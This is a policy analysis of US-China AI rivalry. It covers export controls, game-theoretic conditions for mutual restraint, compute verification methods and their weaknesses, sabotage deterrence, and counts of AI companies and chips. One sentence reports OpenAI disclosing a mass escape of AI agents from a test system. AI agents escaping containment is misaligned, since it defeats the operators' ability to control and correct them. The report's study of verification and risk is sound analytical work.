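The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and by December was lobbying Congress against the MATCH Act. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the act "extremely ill-advised", according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimated €5–7 billion, or roughly 15–21% of ASML's 2025 sales, but said ASML could sell most of the affected machines to other customers. The immediate loss might therefore be modest, and the Dutch also object on grounds of autonomy.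 Jetten said that Europe must be able to determine its own economic future.

The MATCH Act is designed to leave allies little choice. Washington can extend its rules to foreign machines that contain enough American parts or depend on American technology. This might work for some years, but it would also give foreign manufacturers a reason to design machines without American parts.

American policy has been unsteady as well. In January 2026 Washington made it easier to license H200 sales to China, but it now wants its allies to tighten their own controls. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its leading models, with no exception for allies. According to Fudan University's account, Anthropic had to disable the models for everyone because it could not easily separate users by country. An ally that gives up Chinese customers in exchange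 for American AI would want assurance that it won't lose access again.

Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left a certification scheme that required its members to restrict trade, others might follow until the scheme collapsed. Losing the United States would do the most damage because of its chip designers and large market.

### What the strategy needs to be true about capacity

This strategy depends on how many advanced chips China can make and how soon, and hardly at all on how many AI companies it has. The coalition keeps its leverage only while the chips Chinese factories make fall well short of what Chinese developers want, in both quantity and quality. China might also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it has enough electricity and money.

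This view also depends on China getting few chips from abroad compared with its own supply. The House committee describes large leaks. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly used about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and TSMC unknowingly made nearly three million components that ended up with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The Commerce Department moved against overseas chip rental in November 2026, but such a rule works only if data-centre operators know who their customers really are.

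Computing power must also remain decisive in AI development. If Chinese companies can stay a few months behind with a small fraction of American computing power, denying them more chips would not keep dangerous abilities out of their models for long. Finally, other countries must want what the coalition offers more than what China offers. A government that can run a good Chinese open-weight model on chips it already owns has less to lose by staying outside the coalition.

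A ceiling on training that China hasn't joined would need nearly all of this to hold, because members would have to keep Chinese developers below it by controlling those developers' hardware. A shared testing standard would need much less, mainly a market that Chinese companies want to sell to.

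## The view that rivalry rules out a binding agreement

Many people in Washington and Beijing doubt that either government would sign a serious AI agreement and keep it, though they may accept that such an agreement needs China. They disagree with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in September 2026 that an AI deal between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would be "like a one-page document" and should win both of them the Nobel peace prize. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports his remark and also disagrees with it.

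A government might refuse a limit because it would rather race, or it might want the limit but refuse because it expects the other side to cheat. Inspections can help with the fear of cheating, but they don't change a preference for racing.

### What each side suspects

Americans who hold this view think a deal would in practice slow only the United States. Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* already described lawmakers in both countries backing away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind.

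American officials also question whether Beijing negotiates in good faith. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry called this technique, known as distillation, normal industry practice. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* reports that American diplomats complain that China ended climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. A government that did so could also drop an AI agreement over an unrelated dispute. Seth Center, who led the American team in the 2024 AI talks, objects to China's "heavily 'scripted' approach". Several Chinese agencies oversee AI, which makes it hard to know whom to negotiate with.

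The Chinese version of this view starts from the chip controls. In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a global AI slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. He expected such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The state-backed newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It is easy to see why the offer was badly received, whatever Amodei's motives, since a Chinese official who accepted a slowdown on those terms would be helping to make China's disadvantage permanent.

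Some of the people building the models feel the same way. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek who expects AI to match him at programming within a year. Liu writes that if he slacked off, "other companies' models would develop all the same". He also says he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to give everyone cheap access to the best AI.

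This distrust is real, but it can change. An adviser to the Chinese government says Beijing may no longer insist on linking AI talks to chip supplies, because Chinese laboratories have released a string of impressive models since April. Beijing is also worried about the technology. When OpenAI disclosed a mass escape of AI agents from a test system, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control". In ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said a formal agreement "may be near impossible", but that the two presidents could still make room for progress by acknowledging shared risks. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University expected little more than a statement of principles without "some accident or crisis". Days later the presidents agreed on a channel for incident warnings, which was slightly more than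 Jiang had expected, but the channel does not restrict anyone's AI development.

### When holding back pays

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A simple game shows how confident each side must be. In this game, each government likes mutual restraint best but thinks that holding back alone would be a disaster. The payoffs below are invented. Higher is better, and the American payoff comes first in each pair.

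| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | −6, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −6 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States does better by holding back too (3 rather than 2). If China races, the United States does better by racing (1 rather than −6). Let p be the probability, in Washington's eyes, that China will hold back. Holding back is the better choice when

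3p − 6(1 − p) > 2p + 1(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 7/8.

The same calculation applies to Beijing, so two governments that both prefer restraint will race unless each is almost 90% sure that the other will hold back.

Now let d be the probability that a government catches the other cheating in time to start racing again before it has lost anything important. When that happens, both get 1. The condition becomes

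p > 7(1 − d) ÷ (8 − 6d)

If the chance of catching a cheat is 50% (d = 0.5), each side still has to be 70% sure that the other will hold back too. If the chance is 90% (d = 0.9), being 27% sure is enough. Governments that barely trust each other can therefore hold back if verification is very good, but mediocre verification helps surprisingly little.

Catching a cheat only counts towards d if

time to detect + time to respond < time the cheat needs to gain a decisive lead

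If a country that broke the agreement needed six months to gain a decisive lead, and its rival needed four months to restart a halted training programme, the rival's inspectors would have two months to find the violation and convince their government of it. Keeping idle chips in working order would shorten the restart but also make cheating quicker.

Trump's remark suggests less friendly preferences, in which winning alone is better than mutual restraint. If the 2s in the table become 4s, then without verification racing is better whatever the other side does. With verification, if the other side is holding back, holding back too is better when 3 > 4(1 − d) + d, or d > 1/3. Verification could therefore keep even a government with these preferences in an agreement.

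Verification can't help if a government likes an open race at least as much as mutual restraint. The United States might, because it is ahead and expects to win. China might if a ceiling on training would keep it in second place. In either case, the rivalry rules out a ceiling until that government changes its mind about the danger or the other side offers better terms.

The −6 also applies only to agreements that would seriously disadvantage a government that kept them alone. A government that reports its own accidents gives up very little if the other doesn't, so a warning channel requires much less confidence that the other will comply. The presidents also gave up little in their November understanding on military AI. According to AsiaOne, Scott Bessent told CNBC that it requires a human to be involved before any "major military operation", so smaller operations could still go ahead without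 one.

### What inspectors could detect

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks: making sure nobody misuses known chips, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding any chips a government has hidden. A sensible cheat will use the route with the weakest checks, so the detection rate d in the game is roughly the lowest of the three rates. Near-perfect inspection of declared data centres is worth little if a government can easily run a secret one.

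Inspectors could start visiting known data centres now to count chips and install cameras. Cameras can show that the chips haven't left the building, but not what they are computing. The most complete evidence of that would come from the chips themselves, if each one kept a signed record of the code and data it ran. But the government under inspection controls the building and has plenty of time to attack the chips. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of the relevant security features. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing four million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion.

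A simpler on-chip method would only count operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Secure counters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread.

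Sensors outside the chip avoid some of these problems. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A program given examples of permitted work but none of training flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous use, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

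The program also gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but if every chip behaved like that, a 100,000-chip data centre would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A bigger weakness is that the operator can cheat while the inspectors are recording the permitted work. The alarm threshold was set from 28 minutes of recording, and adding 90 seconds of training to that recording stopped the program from detecting one kind of hidden training altogether, without anything alerting the inspectors.

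Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared training run to see if they get the same result, though the two governments would first have to build a data centre that both trusted not to leak. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic entering and leaving a cluster for later checking, but the design is still schematic.

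Preventing large training runs may be easier than recognising them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry answers to users but not the much larger flow of data needed for the groups to train a model together efficiently. This needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the power cut off, which is easy to check.

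For new chips, the main tool is a registry that tracks each one from the factory to its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips. Factories whose output inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production, so Beijing would need to open its chip plants to inspectors or close them.

A registry lists where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. The chip responds to signals from servers in known places, and the delay gives the maximum distance between them, since no signal travels faster than light. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device respond in its place. Location checks therefore need more secure chips than today's, and even a reliable check would not show what the chip was doing.

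Hidden chips are the hardest part of verifying an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but have identified the data centres housing only 15% of the total. The search for data centres covered only large, visible sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search.

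A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. One program for analysing satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. Electricity records can reveal a load that stays constant day and night, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and inspectors would need the power company's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a government had deliberately hidden, though intelligence agencies may be able to do better than public research.

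Hidden sites are a serious problem for a low ceiling. A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at half speed would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues in a little over a day. It would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷, the ceiling in two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A high ceiling is therefore much easier to verify, but it permits much more powerful models. Its verification advantage also shrinks as better algorithms reduce the computing a dangerous model needs, and as developers get better at training one model across many small sites.

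Whistleblowers can expose any kind of violation, and governments could set up programmes for them now. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited more than 1,200 on Gemini. A group that large would struggle to keep a secret, but a government could give the work to a small, closely watched team, which could shrink as AI takes over more of the research. In either country, an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret state project would also risk prosecution for espionage.

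The sceptics are right that governments could not verify a strict ceiling today with the confidence the game requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more hopeful, because physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. But rivals are reluctant to give each other that access. American officials already allege that China sends spies to informal AI dialogues between academics and retired officials, and they would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into the data centres that OpenAI uses.

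### What arms control suggests

Rivalry alone doesn't rule out a binding agreement, even on weapons that both sides consider vital. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections despite deep mistrust. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's sites. The two countries also told each other where their nuclear bases were. In nuclear inspections generally, staff from the host country accompany the inspectors to protect its secrets.

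Missile violations were easier to verify, though, because the treaty banned the whole class and a single missile was proof of a violation. A data centre is legal, and whether it breaks a ceiling depends on what its chips are computing. A complete shutdown of AI chips would be closer to the missile ban, but few governments would want one. Detection also wasn't enough to save the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

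### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Someone who thinks a treaty is impossible still has to decide what to do about a rival that gets close to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes an answer. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They argue that a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

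In the game, if winning alone is worth 4 points and a cheat who gets caught loses a further 5 to sabotage, a detection rate of 1/8 is enough to deter cheating, rather than the 1/3 needed without sabotage. The threat of sabotage requires no signed agreement, and because it lowers the payoff from racing itself, it can also deter a government that prefers an open race to mutual restraint, which verification cannot do.

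It still depends on detection, however, because a government can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. If its intelligence is wrong, it may attack an ordinary data centre. Work spread over many sites would be harder to disable than work in one building. The threat must also be believable, and bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war far worse than most of the harms the bombing was meant to prevent. Covert sabotage is more believable, but it might delay a project by only weeks.

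The two sides would also need to agree on which projects count as a bid for dominance. The Cold War threat was to retaliate against a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas AI companies routinely start larger training runs every year. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about what counts, one might attack a project that the other considered normal. Deterrence could therefore work without China signing an agreement, but the two governments would still need to talk to make it safe.

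## How many AI companies each country has

By nearly every count, the United States has more AI companies than China, but the size of its lead is much less certain. Published figures range from 0.7 to 12 American companies for each Chinese one, mostly because the compilers counted different things.

### Existing companies

The main Chinese figures come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under China's industry ministry. Tong (2026) reports in *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* that CAICT counted 37,664 AI companies worldwide in September 2025. The United States had 13,725 and China had 6,003, or 2.3 American companies for each Chinese one. Together they had 52% of the total. Britain, India and Canada came next.

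A ministry official told a conference in Beijing in December 2026 that China had more than 6,600 AI enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). That is higher than the ministry's earlier figure, but there is no matching American figure from which to calculate a new ratio.

Neither article defines an AI company, and CAICT has revised its count for September 2025. Xinhua's *China's AI industry thrives with over 5,300 enterprises* (2025) gave CAICT's total for that month as just over 5,300, or 15% of the world's AI companies. By April 2026, the figure for the same month was 6,003, about 13% higher. Growth can't explain a change in a past month's total, so CAICT must have found more companies or broadened its definition. The world total rose too, and China's share changed by only about one percentage point.

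This makes it hard to say how fast the Chinese industry is growing. The ministry's figures, in Xinhua's *China home to over 5,000 AI companies* (2025), show a rise from just over 1,400 companies to more than 5,000 in five years. Much of that growth is probably real, but an old software company can also join the total by adding AI to its products. Caixin's *U.S. and China Lead the World in Championing AI* (2023) reports that the accounting firm KPMG and China's ZGC Industry Institute found 5,734 Chinese AI companies in June 2023, more than CAICT's first figure for September 2025. KPMG and ZGC put the American total at 13,000, which again gives a ratio of 2.3.

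The ratio is not necessarily more reliable than the totals, even though a looser definition should add companies on both sides. For example, the *IFF Global Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness Index Report*, from the International Finance Forum, a non-governmental organisation based in Beijing, used a very loose definition. It included any company whose products or services involve AI, plus established firms that supply the industry with hardware, software or computing power. In October 2024 it found about 55,000 companies worldwide, 46% more than CAICT found a year later.

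The forum's American total, 20,298, was also about 50% higher than CAICT's. But it found only 2,065 companies in mainland China, about a third of CAICT's number, which gives a ratio of 9.8 American companies to each Chinese one. China's industry can't have tripled in eleven months. The most likely explanation is that the forum's data, which it compiled with an analytics organisation called Deep Knowledge Group, covers Chinese companies poorly.

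### Newly funded companies

Stanford HAI's AI Index counts AI companies that have recently raised money, using data from the firm Quid. According to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2025), Quid tracks more than 8 million companies through the commercial databases Capital IQ and Crunchbase. Quid identifies AI companies by searching for keywords in their descriptions and on their websites, and the index includes those that have raised more than $1.5 million.

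The United States has far more newly funded AI companies than China. Stanford HAI reports 1,953 in the United States in 2025, 172 in Britain and 161 in China, so the American total is 12 times the Chinese one. For 2024, Voronoi's *The United States is the AI Capital of the World* (2025) gives 1,073 companies for the United States and 98 for China, a ratio of 11 to 1. China was third behind Britain in that year too.

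Ma (2024), in *The U.S. reigns supreme in AI startups*, reports another frequently quoted count, from the financial data company S&P Global, of 5,509 AI companies founded in the United States between 2013 and 2023 and 1,446 founded in China, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. This count is not independent evidence. Voronoi's *The US Leads the World in Artificial Intelligence Startups* has the same two numbers and takes them from Quid, through the 2024 edition of the AI Index. S&P's investment totals for the two countries also match those that AAU, an association of American universities, quotes from that edition. S&P's count also seems to contain a mistake, since Quid counted companies that were newly funded in those years, not newly founded, and some of them may be much older.

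Quid's figures for past years also change. Adding the 2024 and 2025 figures to the total for 2013–2023 gives 8,535 American companies and 1,705 Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI's latest totals for 2013–2025 are 8,909 and 1,766, a ratio of 5 to 1. Quid has presumably added several hundred companies to earlier years, and the most recent figures may rise too.

### A top 100 with China ahead

*全球人工智能企业科技创新指数报告 2026* (2026) ranks 100 AI companies, of which 51 are Chinese and 37 are American. The ranking comes from 八月瓜科技创新研究院, a Beijing think tank known in English as the Bayuegua Institute of Science and Technology Innovation.

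The institute took its candidates from existing lists, including the Forbes AI 50 and the Hurun Research Institute's top 50 Chinese AI companies. The Forbes list for 2025 had 42 American companies and no Chinese ones, according to Global Market Report (2025), a South Korean survey. The Hurun list includes only Chinese companies, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Leads in China's Top 50 AI Companies List* (2026). In a ranking that combines such lists, the balance between the two countries depends a good deal on how many companies the compiler takes from each.

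The scoring relies heavily on patents. At least nine of the 20 indicators concern them, including the number of applications, the share granted and the number of citations. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that now calls itself Z.ai, filed 113 AI patents in three years and OpenAI filed 39, but few people would conclude that Zhipu is ahead. Patent offices had also granted a smaller share of Zhipu's applications, about 22% compared with 41% of OpenAI's.

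The institute also decided how many places each part of the industry would get. It gave 40 to companies that build applications, where China leads 21 to 13, 20 to infrastructure companies such as chip designers, where China leads 13 to 6, and 20 to companies that make development tools, where the United States leads 11 to 5. A list with more toolmakers and fewer application companies would probably have included more American companies and fewer Chinese ones. China leads 7 to 3 in the ten places for model developers, but the institute describes China as ahead in numbers and the United States in technology.

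The table below puts the counts in order of their ratios.

| Source | Date | Companies counted | United States | China | American companies per Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI (Quid data) | 2025 | Newly funded | 1,953 | 161 | 12 |
| Voronoi (Quid data) | 2024 | Newly funded | 1,073 | 98 | 11 |
| International Finance Forum | October 2024 | Existing, loose definition | 20,298 | 2,065 | 9.8 |
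| Stanford HAI (Quid data) | 2013–2025 | Newly funded | 8,909 | 1,766 | 5.0 |
| Ma (S&P, from Quid data) | 2013–2023 | Newly funded | 5,509 | 1,446 | 3.8 |
| Tong (CAICT data) | September 2025 | Existing | 13,725 | 6,003 | 2.3 |
| Caixin (KPMG and ZGC data) | June 2023 | Existing | 13,000 | 5,734 | 2.3 |
| Bayuegua | March 2026 | Top 100 | 37 | 51 | 0.7 |

### Why the ratios differ

CAICT counts all the companies that exist at one time, while Quid counts only those that raised money during a period. The number raising money can grow much faster than the total number of companies. Quid also leaves out companies that never raised $1.5 million from private investors.

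The number of American companies Quid has recorded since 2013 is 65% of CAICT's American total, but the equivalent figure for Chinese companies is only 29%. Measured this way, Quid's coverage is 2.2 times as high for the United States, which accounts for the difference between CAICT's ratio of 2.3 American companies to each Chinese one and Quid's long-run ratio of 5.

The rest comes from a recent boom. Between 2013 and 2023 Quid recorded an average of about 500 newly funded American companies a year and about 130 Chinese ones. By 2025 the American figure had nearly quadrupled, while the Chinese figure was only about a fifth above its average. This makes the ratio for 2025 alone 2.4 times the ratio for the whole period. Altogether,

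12 ≈ 2.3 (existing companies) × 2.2 (coverage) × 2.4 (recent boom)

These factors are rough, partly because Quid's totals include companies that have since closed. But they suggest that the 12 to 1 ratio mostly reflects the funding boom and Quid's coverage rather than the size of the American lead.

The boom is real, but it's harder to say why Quid covers so few Chinese companies. Some may have raised money that Quid didn't record. Stanford HAI warns that the data leaves out China's government guidance funds, investment funds that the state sets up to make a profit and serve its own priorities. A startup that relied on such a fund might not appear in the data.

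Other Chinese companies don't need investors because they belong to larger organisations. In August 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published a dataset that doesn't rely on funding to identify companies. 虎嗅网's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, explains the method. RAND first gathered 26,629 companies that had hired machine-learning engineers, published AI papers, held AI patents or appeared in model rankings. It then narrowed the list to 1,181 American and Chinese companies that develop AI.

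More than half of the Chinese companies in the dataset belong to larger groups whose main business is something else, such as running an electricity grid or making cars, compared with 28.8% of the American companies. About 16% of the Chinese companies develop AI only for use inside their own group. A power company's AI subsidiary can get its money from its parent, so it would be missing from Quid's figures even if Quid recorded every private deal in China.

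What the companies sell may also affect the count. According to 刘 (2026), in *美智库*, a Chinese adaptation of the RAND report, 61% of the US companies sell only software, compared with 26% of the Chinese ones. Chinese developers work more on robots, self-driving vehicles and factory equipment. A keyword search will easily find a startup that sells a chatbot, but it could miss a manufacturer whose website describes its product as a mining truck.

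Quid's annual count also omits some very large American developers. Google has one of the world's leading AI laboratories, but it is left out because it is not a newly funded startup. The count is useful for studying venture capital but is a poor guide to who develops AI.

Some compilers also have an interest in the result. CAICT belongs to the ministry responsible for developing the industry, and growth in the number of companies makes that ministry's policy look successful. Bayuegua describes China's national AI strategy as the fundamental guide for its ranking, and takes its patent data from its own database. But a compiler's interests don't reliably predict its figures. CAICT still finds more than twice as many companies in the United States as in China, and the lowest Chinese total among the counts of existing companies comes from a forum in Beijing. Vague definitions and incomplete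 databases are probably bigger problems than bias.

### From thousands of companies to about a dozen

Very few of these companies build leading models. Counting only unicorns, private companies worth more than $1 billion, narrows the field. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reported 271 AI unicorns worldwide in July 2025, 71 of them Chinese. Tong puts the world total at 286 in September, of which only 55 focused on large language models, the type of model behind ChatGPT. The others worked in areas such as business software, healthcare and self-driving cars.

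The RAND dataset gives a larger number, around 240 companies in the two countries together. About 20% of the companies in each country develop foundation models, meaning large models that can be adapted to many tasks. Most of these companies are probably far from the frontier, and some may have since stopped developing them. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告 (2025 年)* (2026) reports that the number of companies still actively developing and releasing new base models has fallen markedly.

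Model counts also depend on definitions. According to China Daily, China had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models by July 2025, or 40%, the most of any country. Many of these are probably variations on a few base models. The United States leads in notable models, with 50 to China's 30 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That ratio of 1.7 to 1 is smaller than the ratio in any of the broad company counts.

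A few companies released most of the notable models in each country. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI released 43 of the 50 American models. Alibaba and five other companies released 26 of the 30 Chinese models. Alibaba alone released 11, compared with 14 in the previous eleven years combined.

The next table lists the main developers. Its company descriptions come mainly from Bayuegua, and its model counts come from Stanford HAI.

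| Developer | Country | Description | Best-known models | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | AI specialist and maker of ChatGPT | GPT | 19 |
| Google | United States | Search, software and cloud group that also designs AI chips | Gemini | 12 |
| Anthropic | United States | AI specialist with an emphasis on safety and many customers in finance, law and medicine | Claude | 7 |
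| xAI | United States | Elon Musk's AI company | Grok | 5 |
| Meta | United States | Social media group that owns Facebook | Llama | 3 |
| Alibaba | China | Online shopping and cloud group | Qwen | 11 |
| DeepSeek | China | AI specialist, strong in programming and mathematics | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| ByteDance | China | Social media group that owns TikTok | Doubao | 3 |
| Moonshot AI | China | AI specialist known for handling very long texts | Kimi | 3 |
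| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | AI specialist in general-purpose models | GLM | 3 |
| MiniMax | China | AI specialist, strong in speech and video | MiniMax-M1 | 2 |

The last column measures how often a company released a notable model, not how good its best model was. A developer that publishes several versions a year will score higher than one that puts the same effort into a single model. The figures come from a snapshot Stanford HAI took in February 2026. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, so the totals for 2025 may still rise.

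The table has six Chinese developers and five American ones, but these similar counts don't mean the two industries are about equal, because the developers differ in size. Six leading Chinese AI firms together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

### What a company count can show about an agreement

The number of AI companies in China gives little support to the claim that an AI agreement needs China, though people who make the claim often cite it. If every country except China joined an agreement, it would cover the home countries of 84% of the world's AI companies on CAICT's figures and 96% on the International Finance Forum's. By the same reasoning, an agreement needs the United States most, because if every country except the United States joined, the share would be about 64% on CAICT's figures and 63% on the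 forum's.

By the forum's figures, China ranks sixth in number of AI companies, behind countries including India, Britain, Japan and Canada. India has almost twice as many as China. If the number of companies determined how much an AI agreement needs a country, it would need India almost twice as much as China, which hardly anyone thinks is true.

The number of notable models is a better reason to include China than the number of companies. Developers based in China made 30 of the 95 notable models of 2025, almost a third, and an agreement without China would leave out their home country. That share is about twice China's share of companies in CAICT's count and more than eight times its share in the forum's. China matters to a ceiling on training because of Alibaba, DeepSeek and a few others, and it would matter just as much without its other 6,600 companies.

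For other rules, the thousands of smaller companies matter. A testing standard that applied only to the original developers of open-weight models would miss changes other companies made to them later. A standard that also covered those companies would need a regulator able to deal with thousands of firms, and a company count gives a rough idea of how much work that would be. By contrast, officials enforcing a high ceiling on training in China might need to watch only about six developers and the owners of the data centres they use.

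A ceiling on training compute would affect more developers if governments set it lower. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it would affect only the few companies that can afford such large training runs. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the level that Scher and colleagues propose, it would affect more of the 240 or so foundation-model developers in the RAND dataset. The number would also grow as chips got cheaper, so a list of today's leading developers is a poor guide to whom an agreement would have to cover in five years.

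None of the definitions behind these counts would work in a treaty, which would do better to define the activity it restricts. If a treaty applied to companies that describe themselves as AI companies, a developer could escape it by changing its description. If it applied to companies whose main business is AI, it could miss Google and Alibaba, as well as the many Chinese developers that belong to power companies and car makers. A ceiling on training runs would apply to any organization that trained an oversized model, whether it was OpenAI or a bank.

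A count by country shows where companies are headquartered, which may not be where they train their models. If Malaysia joined an agreement and China didn't, Malaysian law could still limit what ByteDance did with the Nvidia chips it has reportedly used there. An agreement without China could therefore affect some Chinese developers, but only while they needed computing power abroad.

Finally, a list of AI companies can leave out the companies an agreement would depend on most. Bayuegua's top 100 includes 14 AI chip companies, among them Nvidia, Intel and China's Cambricon, but not the chip manufacturer TSMC. An agreement that tracked chips from the factory onwards would need TSMC's cooperation far more than that of most listed companies.

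## How much computing power each country has

A limit on AI training would fail without China's participation only if Chinese developers could get enough chips to exceed it. No government publishes a count of the AI chips on its territory, so the best figures are outside estimates based on trade and company records. Epoch AI has made two estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power, one about twice the other.

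### Two estimates of China's share

The higher estimate comes from Epoch AI, which uses customs records to work out where AI hardware has gone and adds the chips that China makes itself. This method produced the figures of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China since 2022.

The lower estimate is based on chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how its researchers use earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage to estimate how many chips each designer has delivered. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides those chips among their owners, using evidence such as capital spending. It finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Google owned about 25%, or the equivalent of 5 million H100s, which implies a world total of around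 20 million.

Customs records show where a chip went, while sales records show who bought it. If a Malaysian company buys Nvidia servers and resells them to a firm in Shenzhen, an estimate based on sales won't count them as Chinese, but one based on customs records may, if someone declares them on arrival. This seems to happen, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

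Smuggling probably explains most of the difference between the 5% and 10% estimates. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The world total already includes these chips, counted under other owners, so reassigning them to China raises its share to between 8% and 9%. Error in either estimate could account for the rest. The sales figure stops at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI published the customs figure in October 2026. If China's share kept falling in between, the difference in dates should have made the customs figure lower, not higher.

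Neither estimate counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as part of China's share. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks who owns chips, not who uses them. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. China's true share could therefore be somewhat above 10%, but the estimates would have to be very wrong for it to be close to the American share.

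### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about as much computing power as xAI had at the time. China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of its AI computing power at the median estimate and more than half at the top of the range.

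The researchers made the estimate in two ways. The first starts from chips that indictments and journalists allege went missing, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the authorities and the press notice a quarter of all smuggling, the true figure would be four times as high, or 1.2 million. But some allegations may be false, and some missing chips may never have reached China. Discounting for both gives a median of about 530,000.

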